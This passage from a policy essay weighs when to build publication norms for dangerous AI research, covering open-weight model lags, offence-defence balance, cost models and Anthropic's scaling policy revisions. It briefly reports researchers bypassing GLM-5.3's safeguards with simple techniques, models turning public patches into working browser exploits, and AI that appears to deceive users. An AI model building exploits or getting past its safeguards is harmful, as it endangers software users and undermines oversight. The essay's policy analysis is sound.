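He feared that openness would lead to a close race in the long run. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader has only a small lead, mostly from more computing power or data. Suppose that making a superintelligent system controllable takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise ready. A team with a two-year lead could do this work and stay ahead, but a team with a lead of a few weeks would have to let somebody less careful overtake it. Openness would make it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI, but it could also take away the leader's chance to stop and make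 the system safe.

Bostrom then asked whether the best policy might change over time. If advanced AI is far off, anything a lab publishes today will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so publishing it now won't make the final race tighter. A project could start open, collect the benefits and become closed later. This is probably the clearest argument for waiting in the literature, because it explains why a distant danger should change what people do today.

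He saw two problems with it. Openness might become so entrenched, through culture or through promises that labs can't easily break, that no lab could close when the time came. And if labs keep the option of closing, their present openness can't reassure anyone that they will share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

The plan also needs someone to recognise the right moment to close and an agreed way of doing it. These are publication norms, so a lab that intends to close later has good reason to write them in advance. The argument concerns a race to build superintelligence. It applies poorly to a paper that contains a working method of attack, which may cause harm the following week even if superintelligence is far away.

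Bostrom judged different kinds of openness separately, and considered sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't give away too much else. A field could adopt that norm immediately, whatever its members believe about timelines.

### Slow diffusion and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* is now the main source for people who want to prepare for AI without restricting it in advance. The essay argues that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", as Narayanan puts it in slides of the same title. After a capability is invented, companies still have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

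Kapoor and Narayanan reject the conclusion that dangerous uses will also arrive slowly, because an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse is based on the offence-defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it).

Kapoor and Narayanan use software testing as their example. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them free. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and used the tools more effectively. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attacks did damage in the internet's early years, when fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines,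 and that government help might plausibly have reduced the damage.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took up Kapoor and Narayanan's framework. By their account, he agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but disagreed about safety. He thought AI was abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and concluded that governments might have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it responds to harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government.

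A publication norm that researchers adopt voluntarily doesn't bypass any government process. It may well be precautionary, and it may burden people who mean no harm, but it falls near the mild end of their scale. They also put voluntary pre-release testing there, and said it could give defenders more time if done well.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose early preparation in general. In their 2025 essay, they recommend early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, whatever course AI takes. They also endorse "anticipatory AI ethics", which includes identifying problems as early as possible and developing norms. They argue against restricting AI early, so people who cite them against designing publication norms are stretching the argument.

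Other critics accept some of their policies but reject the reasoning. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with older technologies. It argues for building up defences on the grounds that AI is abnormal.

A more practical weakness is that somebody has to build resilience. A hospital that has not repaired its software is still vulnerable, even if repair would have been the better policy. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades.

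### Signs that the wait is over

People who favour waiting have named several developments that would change their minds. The most specific is a shift in the offence-defence balance. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called restrictions on AI's hacking abilities counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". A year later they wrote that AI might shift the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that limits on access might then help in the short run. But they thought such limits could gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download were not far behind the best closed ones.

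Another sign would be adoption too fast for regulation to come in time. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, and they called the rate of adoption a key thing to track.

They also watch for recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. In November he and two colleagues started an organisation that will, among other things, try to measure it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say they want early warning. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI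 agents produced, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

One impressive or disappointing product would not be enough reason to change one's view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticizes readers who moved towards its view merely because GPT-5 disappointed them, and the same standard should apply to readers who move away from it because of one strong release.

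Lipton thought withholding GPT-2 was pointless because OpenAI was not ahead of everyone else. This implies a different test, whether other labs could soon match the result, and his objection would not apply to a dangerous result that they couldn't. The lab that found such a result would be the first to know, and outsiders would have to take its word unless somebody had already arranged an independent check.

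## The view that restricting publication fails at any date

Some critics of publication norms think the timeline makes no difference. If dangerous results get out no matter what their discoverers do, a rule for withholding them will be as useless in twenty years as it is today. Ovadya and Whittlestone connected this view with technologies that are easy to develop or that people have strong incentives to develop.

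Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave an economic reason in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*: the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance drops quickly. A government might be able to track the few computing clusters that can train the best models. It would find it much harder to keep everyone from getting a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year or less.

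Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan called these limits enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner imagined a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues likewise thought that controlling AI's spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

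### Four ways a restriction can fail

One of the four difficulties that Ovadya and Whittlestone named with limiting access to research is the composition problem, in which two pieces of work that look innocent combine into something harmful. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the fixes reach users. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with many ordinary uses. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Anyone reviewing a fix by itself would have seen only a repair, though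 the example isn't perfect, since Z.ai already knew that its model was good at hacking.

The slow drip problem is that research often advances in small steps, with no clear line between safe and dangerous work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of hacking ability on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. A model that gets two steps further than its predecessor doesn't obviously cross a line, and neither does the next one. But progress is sometimes abrupt. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since its testing began. A field could also pick a threshold, as governments do with speed limits, and accept that it is somewhat arbitrary.

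The conflation problem arises when the goal of a whole research field can be used as a weapon. Ovadya and Whittlestone gave the example of convincing dialogue, which could support people or manipulate them on a large scale. Searching for software flaws raises the same problem. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A company might train a model the same way to protect its own software.

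Lastly, rivals may defect, ignoring an agreement and gaining an advantage over those who keep it. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this policy, as Baptista and Chen reported, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Calling Z.ai a defector is slightly unfair, because it had never agreed to Anthropic's policy. It also did part of what a norm might ask, delaying the weights by two weeks for safety work and giving selected security partners early access. How much this achieved is doubtful. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, though they published this result, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

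Even with all four problems unsolved, Ovadya and Whittlestone thought, release practices might do substantial good by slowing the spread of harmful uses.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more

Slowing the spread of a result helps only if attackers would gain more from it than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more.

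| Factor | Publishing favours defenders when |
|---|---|
| Who would have the knowledge anyway | Attackers would soon find it or get it from one another, and defenders would not |
| Who can absorb and apply it | Defenders can act on it, while attackers still lack skills, money or other knowledge |
| Resources for finding a solution | The news brings many more people to work on a defence |
| Whether a good solution exists | A small change removes the weakness, or detecting the attack is enough to stop it |
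| Cost of spreading the solution | One organisation can make the change for everybody, or users adopt it readily |

The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A state with its own AI researchers may gain little from a paper, and a beginner may not understand it. A new insight is most useful to experts who were close to finding it themselves, code to people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model to people who couldn't afford the training. So a lab that publishes its paper can still limit who benefits by withholding the model.

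This weakens the common argument that restricting publication is futile because the attackers who matter most can rebuild anything. Shevlane and Dafoe thought people should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Many will have less talent and computing power than a state.

They also refused to treat the likelihood that another research group will publish the same thing as a reason to publish. If every group uses this excuse, they will all publish, and each group's prediction about the others will come true. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This argument is persuasive when the groups might agree on a rule, but much less so when the other group is a company in a rival country that has no intention of joining. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on how much of the field a norm can cover.

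### Repairing software and repairing people

Much of the case for openness in the GPT-2 debate came from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe explained why openness suits that field. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the weakness entirely, and many computers install it automatically. New flaws also appear constantly and are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries, so someone else may well find the same one. Publishing therefore makes sense once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

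Few of these conditions hold elsewhere. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so research on how to make a similar virus might give doctors little to work with. Plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

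Weaknesses in people can be even harder to remove. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful and which no software update can change. Software that detects fake speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging real ones. Attackers can also train against a detector. When GROVER's developers used their own detector to filter the fake-news generator's articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

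Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of science, so a paper could do badly on the factors they weighed and still be worth publishing.

Their account of software is slightly out of date. A published patch reveals the flaw it repairs, but turning a patch into an attack used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It also produced 8 attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The time needed for defence therefore has to include the time it takes to install the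 patch, which may be years for some equipment. SecureWorld's *Alert* relays a warning that owners of old security cameras, door-access panels and heating controls rarely patch them and often don't know what they have.

### What a few months can buy

Suppose a lab finds a serious flaw in a widely used program. Somebody less careful will find it in five months, and writing and installing a patch takes three. If the lab publishes everything today, attackers have three months to use the flaw. If it privately warns the program's makers, users are safe two months before the rediscovery. More generally, if rediscovery takes time R and patching takes time P, a private warning cuts the exposure from P to P − R, or to zero if R is at least as long as P. For a hospital device that takes 24 months to replace, the same five months of secrecy would cut the exposure from 24 months to 19.

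This assumes that the defenders start work on the day of the discovery. If the lab tells nobody, the three months of exposure still happen, but they start five months later.

The rediscovery time is usually the harder number to estimate, and it may be very short for a single flaw. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos. A lab that keeps its model private may therefore have less time than it thinks to get a particular flaw fixed. The separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 also suggest that rivals with strong models don't need a leak to find flaws.

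### How quickly others catch up

For models, the best available evidence is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability from January 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

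The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, matched the model's hacking ability to that of a closed model released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

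These figures may make rivals look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka also measured from the day a closed model became available, and a lab may have had an equally good private model for some time before that. On the other hand, AISI thought it had slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

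Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of withholding a model. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) records that Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and kept it off the market. GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself, came out in August, so the head start lasted less than five months.

Defenders did use the head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, those with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports Mozilla's count of 423 security bugs fixed in April, after it gained access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla has a large staff and can send updates to its users. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to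 open-source projects. If defenders spend most of a head start finding flaws, much of the repair work will remain when rivals catch up.

Some people think open release would serve defenders better. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has staff who can put a new model to work within hours and most hospitals don't.

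### Where the objection holds

The objection holds against plans to keep an ability from everyone indefinitely when many groups are close to having it and the cost is falling, as is now true of general hacking skill. The objection also holds against secrecy if nobody uses the time to prepare a defence.

The argument is much weaker against short delays, which Toner herself supports. She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies could use to train the operators of power and water systems, build defensive tools and plan for recovery. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by letting this work start sooner. She warns that it might still be too short if AI advances very quickly.

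There is a good case for delaying publication of a software flaw when users can install a patch before anyone else finds the flaw. The objection is also weak against withholding results that few groups could repeat and that nobody can defend against, such as a method for making a dangerous virus for which there is no vaccine. Secrecy might then last for years, and it would delay little defensive work. We can't estimate how many years from lags measured on hacking tests, and AI may shorten the period by making rare expertise common.

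The hardest cases for a publication norm are results that others will soon repeat and that have no easy defence, such as voice cloning. The public won't learn to distrust a familiar voice in a few months, but that might be enough time for banks to change how they confirm large payments. A reasonable norm for such results could be to warn the banks, wait a short time, and then publish.

Where a delay is worthwhile, the short lags are a reason to settle the procedure beforehand. Microsoft's work on DNA screening took ten months, longer than most of the lags measured in 2026. If a lab with a five-month lead spends four months deciding whom to warn, only one month is left to act on the warning.

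## How to weigh the cost of preparing against the cost of being late

Whether to start on publication norms now depends on when a dangerous AI capability will arrive, how long the norms take to build, how much warning the field will get, and whether rules written today would suit the danger when it came. People who study technology policy, environmental economics and existential risk have all faced versions of this choice.

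### The dilemma of control

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and still easy to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they do, it may be too late. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

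Much of that work was about ways around the dilemma. Collingridge advised people to choose options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if those turn out to be wrong. He thought a country could change its plans more easily with many small power stations than with a few large ones. By the same reasoning, a review procedure that a conference can rewrite next year is a better early choice than a large permanent agency.

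Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety risks and found the dilemma real but less disabling than it sounds, partly because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that regulators know how to measure. Similarly, the rules of coordinated disclosure largely suit software flaws found by an AI model, though nobody wrote the rules with such a model in mind. Rules about AI persuasion are more likely to fit poorly, because the harm depends on how people respond, which Parson counted among the hardest conditions for managing a risk. He also listed AI among several loosely defined technologies whose labels cover so many activities that a rule aimed at the label can easily apply to the wrong ones.

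Parson thought society had stronger control over scientific research than over finished products. Funders can attach conditions to grants, and researchers in a small field tend to know one another. This is mildly encouraging for publication norms, although the companies that do much of today's AI research don't depend on grants. For cases where people have to act before they know much, he wanted controls they could later tighten, loosen or redirect.

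### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. Clearing is irreversible. The income from farming is predictable, but nobody knows yet whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it a little later is worth 140 in either case.

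At even odds, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this gain, the option value, is never negative. But it exists only if the owner learns something by waiting and remains free to act on it. Even then, waiting can be the wrong choice, because the owner may lose more in the meantime than the option is worth. The size of the gain varies a lot. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that it mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits, while a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found that it strongly affected what people would pay.

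Applied to AI research, the argument supports two conflicting kinds of delay. Publication is hard to reverse, so a lab that holds back a worrying paper for a few months while it learns more can still choose to publish or withhold it. But the hours people spend designing a norm can't be recovered either, so a field might reasonably put off that work. The OECD found the same tension in climate policy, where a government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions or undo the warming that results if it waits.

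Researchers who wait also miss the practice of running reviews and vetting procedures, though they can still learn by watching capabilities improve.

### Which work should come first

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that when people should work on reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, depends on the kind of work.

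Direct work on a particular danger tends to be worth more later, because threats are harder to understand the further away they are. Ord called this nearsightedness. Somebody might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

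Other work gains from an early start. A field heading the wrong way should change course soon, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of work by others. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. He offered both figures as plausible guesses, so they illustrate how much timing might matter but don't settle any particular case.

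Ord also considered what he called serial depth, meaning that some steps must be done in order however many people are working. Builders can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth, for example. He was less certain about this effect than about the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Writing a detailed rule for a weapon nobody has built is direct work, and nearsightedness is a good reason to put it off. Training reviewers and finding money are closer to the flexible resources Ord wanted people to build first. Building trust between rival labs probably has serial depth, since each lab will want to see the others keep a small agreement before relying on a large one. A person could therefore accept Ord's argument for delay and still start most of the work now. Ord himself allowed for some early research on specific risks, partly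 to learn whether they were credible and partly because a movement that stays abstract too long is hard to sustain.

His advice also assumed there was plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Anyone who expects it much sooner should also move to direct work earlier.

### A worked example

The calculation below uses numbers invented for illustration. It compares a field that builds a publication norm now with one that waits for a clear warning. Costs and harms are measured in the same arbitrary unit.

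| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of building the norm | 10 |
| m | Yearly upkeep, including lost openness | 1 |
| T | Years until the capability arrives | 3 or 20 |
| L | Build time in years | 3 |
| W | Warning time in years | 1 |
| D | Yearly harm that a working norm would avert | 20 |
| q | Fit, the chance that today's norm suits the capability | 0.8 or 0.2 |

The field that waits gets one year of warning but needs three years to build a norm, so it faces the danger without one for two years. In general, this gap is G = max(0, L − W), where L is the time needed to build the norm and W is the warning time. If building the norm costs C and each year of danger without it costs D, waiting costs C + GD, which here is 10 + (2 × 20) = 50.

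The field that prepares pays C now and mT in upkeep until the capability arrives. If its norm fits, it has no gap. If the norm doesn't fit, the field has to rebuild it when the warning comes, and then it pays the same 50 as the field that waited. Its expected cost is C + mT + (1 − q)(C + GD). Both fields pay C at least once, so that part cancels, and preparing is cheaper when

qDG > mT + (1 − q)C.

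The left side is the harm the early norm is expected to avert. The right side is the upkeep plus the expected cost of rebuilding. The comparison ignores discounting. It holds only if T is at least L, because otherwise even a field that starts today will be late.

Suppose the capability is three years away and the fit is good (q = 0.8). The left side, the expected harm averted by the early norm, is 32 units, and the right side is 3 + 2 = 5, so preparing is better by 27. If the capability is instead twenty years away and a norm written today will probably fit badly (q = 0.2), the left side falls to 8 and the right side rises to 20 + 8 = 28, so waiting is better by 20.

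A field has to choose without knowing whether the capability is near or distant. If p is the chance that it is near, preparing and waiting break even when 27p = 20(1 − p), which gives p = 20/47, or about 43%. Someone who thinks the capability is more likely to be distant than near could therefore still have good reason to prepare.

In this example, the date itself matters less than how well the norm fits. Going from the near case to the distant one shifts the result by 47 units, of which 17 come from the extra years of upkeep and 30 from the worse fit. If the norm were as likely to fit after twenty years as after three, preparing would come out ahead by 10 units even in the distant case. A field that expects a long wait should therefore spend its early effort on whatever is least likely to go out of date.

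Changing the other numbers can reverse the answer even if the date stays the same. If a working norm would avert 100 units of harm a year, preparing is better by 12 in the distant case. If the field gets three years of warning, the gap disappears and waiting is better in both cases, though only by 5 when the capability is near. Assuming that publication restrictions always fail amounts to setting D at zero, which makes waiting better in every case.

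Forecasts and the pace of recent AI progress help estimate T and W. Older fields of dangerous research offer some guidance on L, and the AI field's own experiments with publication rules help with q and C.

The calculation favours preparing in two ways. It assumes that the dangerous capability will arrive, but if it never does, the field has wasted the money it spent preparing. It also ignores discounting, which would favour waiting because the costs of preparing come first. However, the calculation undervalues preparing when it treats a norm that doesn't fit as worthless. A field whose rule turns out to be wrong may still have trained reviewers and a way to vet recipients. If these cut the cost of rebuilding from 10 to 5 and the time from three years to two, preparing and waiting would cost the same in the distant case.

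### Drafting now and binding later

A field can also write a draft now and adopt it only if a specified event happens. In the same units, suppose a draft costs 2 to write and another 0.1 a year to keep current, and restricts nobody until it is adopted. If the draft fits when the warning comes, finishing the norm costs another 8. If it doesn't, the field has to start again, which costs 50.

| Expected cost | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 20 years |
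|---|---|---|
| Build the whole norm now | 23 | 70 |
| Wait for the warning | 50 | 50 |
| Draft now, with one year's work left | 18.7 | 45.6 |
| Draft now, with two years' work left | 34.7 | 49.6 |

If a draft leaves one year of work, it is the best choice whether the capabilities are near or distant, because the field can finish the norm within the warning time. If it leaves two years of work, it is barely better than waiting when the capabilities are distant, and much worse than building the whole norm when they are near. A draft is therefore a good compromise only if it deals with the slow parts of the job. A well-worded document that leaves the choice of judges for later may save very little time.

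Adopting a draft on a stated trigger is a form of if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such commitments for AI companies in 2023, described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, the developer also promises to delay a model if the required protections aren't ready. The trigger in his main example is a model whose advice could give a would-be attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them.

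Karnofsky thought people with opposite views about timelines could accept this. Those who expect the capability soon would get protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever come would expect to do little more than run tests. He also considered a version that works as a publication norm, under which nobody may release a model's weights once it passes the trigger. He left open whether that rule would be wise, because open models bring large benefits. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he later proposed six capabilities that might deserve such preparation. Researchers suggested a similar blueprint for governments, which matches possible conditions to policy responses, and Transformer noted the resemblance.

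Karnofsky acknowledged that testing the trigger properly would mean asking novices to build real weapons, so testers rely on harmless substitutes or simply quiz the model. A model that does badly on an easy quiz is probably well below the trigger, but a good score doesn't show that a model has reached it. He also doubted that voluntary promises would hold back companies with a lot of money at stake. He suggested an escape clause that would release a developer from its promises if a rival who ignored the rules was close to building something more capable.

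### How the triggers have held

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2023 became the first company to publish such a policy. In May 2025 it turned on the stricter protections the policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said it had built better filters for dangerous requests and answers because of the policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company wouldn't have done so well without something like it, but wasn't sure the result was worth all the effort. He worked at Anthropic by then and had led the policy's revision, so neither account is independent. Still, the company did apply the protections when its policy called for them, and Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

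The trigger was much less clear than its designers had hoped. Anthropic turned on the protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic could respond to this uncertainty by being cautious with its own models, but it found that the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

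At higher levels of capability, the protections Anthropic had promised were very hard to deliver. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the company's models against foreign governments within about two years without halting development or coming close to it, perhaps for years. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed the threshold. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause, kept its existing protections, and recast some of the harder ones as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026.

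Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many of its earlier commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes, and recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions, and his 2024 paper does discuss escape clauses. He also now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

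Anthropic's admission that its higher triggers didn't work deserves some weight, but it wasn't entirely against the company's interest, because it also released the company from a burdensome promise. Collingridge would probably have approved of how easily Anthropic could correct its policy. The problem is that Anthropic itself decided when to correct the rule that bound it.

A publication norm should be easier to keep than a promise to stop developing AI. Delaying a paper for two months or warning a software vendor sets a lab back far less than a pause would, so the lab has less reason to deny that the norm's trigger has been met. The wording of the trigger still matters. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive its users, and argues that models have already met them or come close. The example shows how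 a loosely worded trigger can be met without anyone agreeing that it has been, though such triggers are easy to choose with hindsight.

An observable trigger, such as an AI model building a working attack on a current web browser, would leave less to argue about, but clear events tend to come late. In the worked example, the field has a year of warning and needs a year to finish a draft. If it spent the first nine months arguing about whether the trigger had been met, it would finish the draft nine months late, and the delay would result in 15 units of harm.

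Anthropic avoided this kind of delay by acting when it could no longer show that a model was safe, without waiting for proof of danger. A group of labs could write the same test into a shared norm. Each lab would still be tempted to judge its own results harmless, so the labs would have to agree beforehand on an outsider who could declare that the norm now applied. They would also have to give that person access to unpublished work.

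## How soon harmful capabilities came, and with how much warning

The 2019 argument depends on whether much more harmful AI was likely soon, which Whittlestone and Ovadya left open. Researchers' forecasts at the time were mostly about when AI would match people at ordinary work. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. They expected it to write high-school essays by 2026 and work as a surgeon by 2053.

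AI can do harm long before it outperforms people at everything. For example, a model that finds software flaws is dangerous even if it can't perform surgery. Someone who read the 45-year figure in 2019 might have wrongly concluded that dangerous AI was far off and that norms could wait.

Short-range predictions weren't very reliable either. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A field that planned to start writing its norms a year before it needed them would be relying on roughly this level of accuracy.

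### How recent forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

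| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
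| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

Most forecasters were right about the economy, so anyone who judged AI by its effect on jobs would have seen little cause for alarm while its abilities grew quickly. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt AI slowly, and their warning that attackers don't have to wait for those organisations.

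Todd thought he had made two forecasting mistakes. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores very low may be only a few such gains away from scoring well. Anyone waiting for a clear sign of danger could easily miss these early gains.

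Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd noted that formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had already argued publicly that AI might advance very fast. Epoch AI scored a different set of predictions, made for 2025, and found the median forecaster roughly right on most tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI, but they did underestimate it at hacking, where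 a publication norm was soon most needed.

### Hacking

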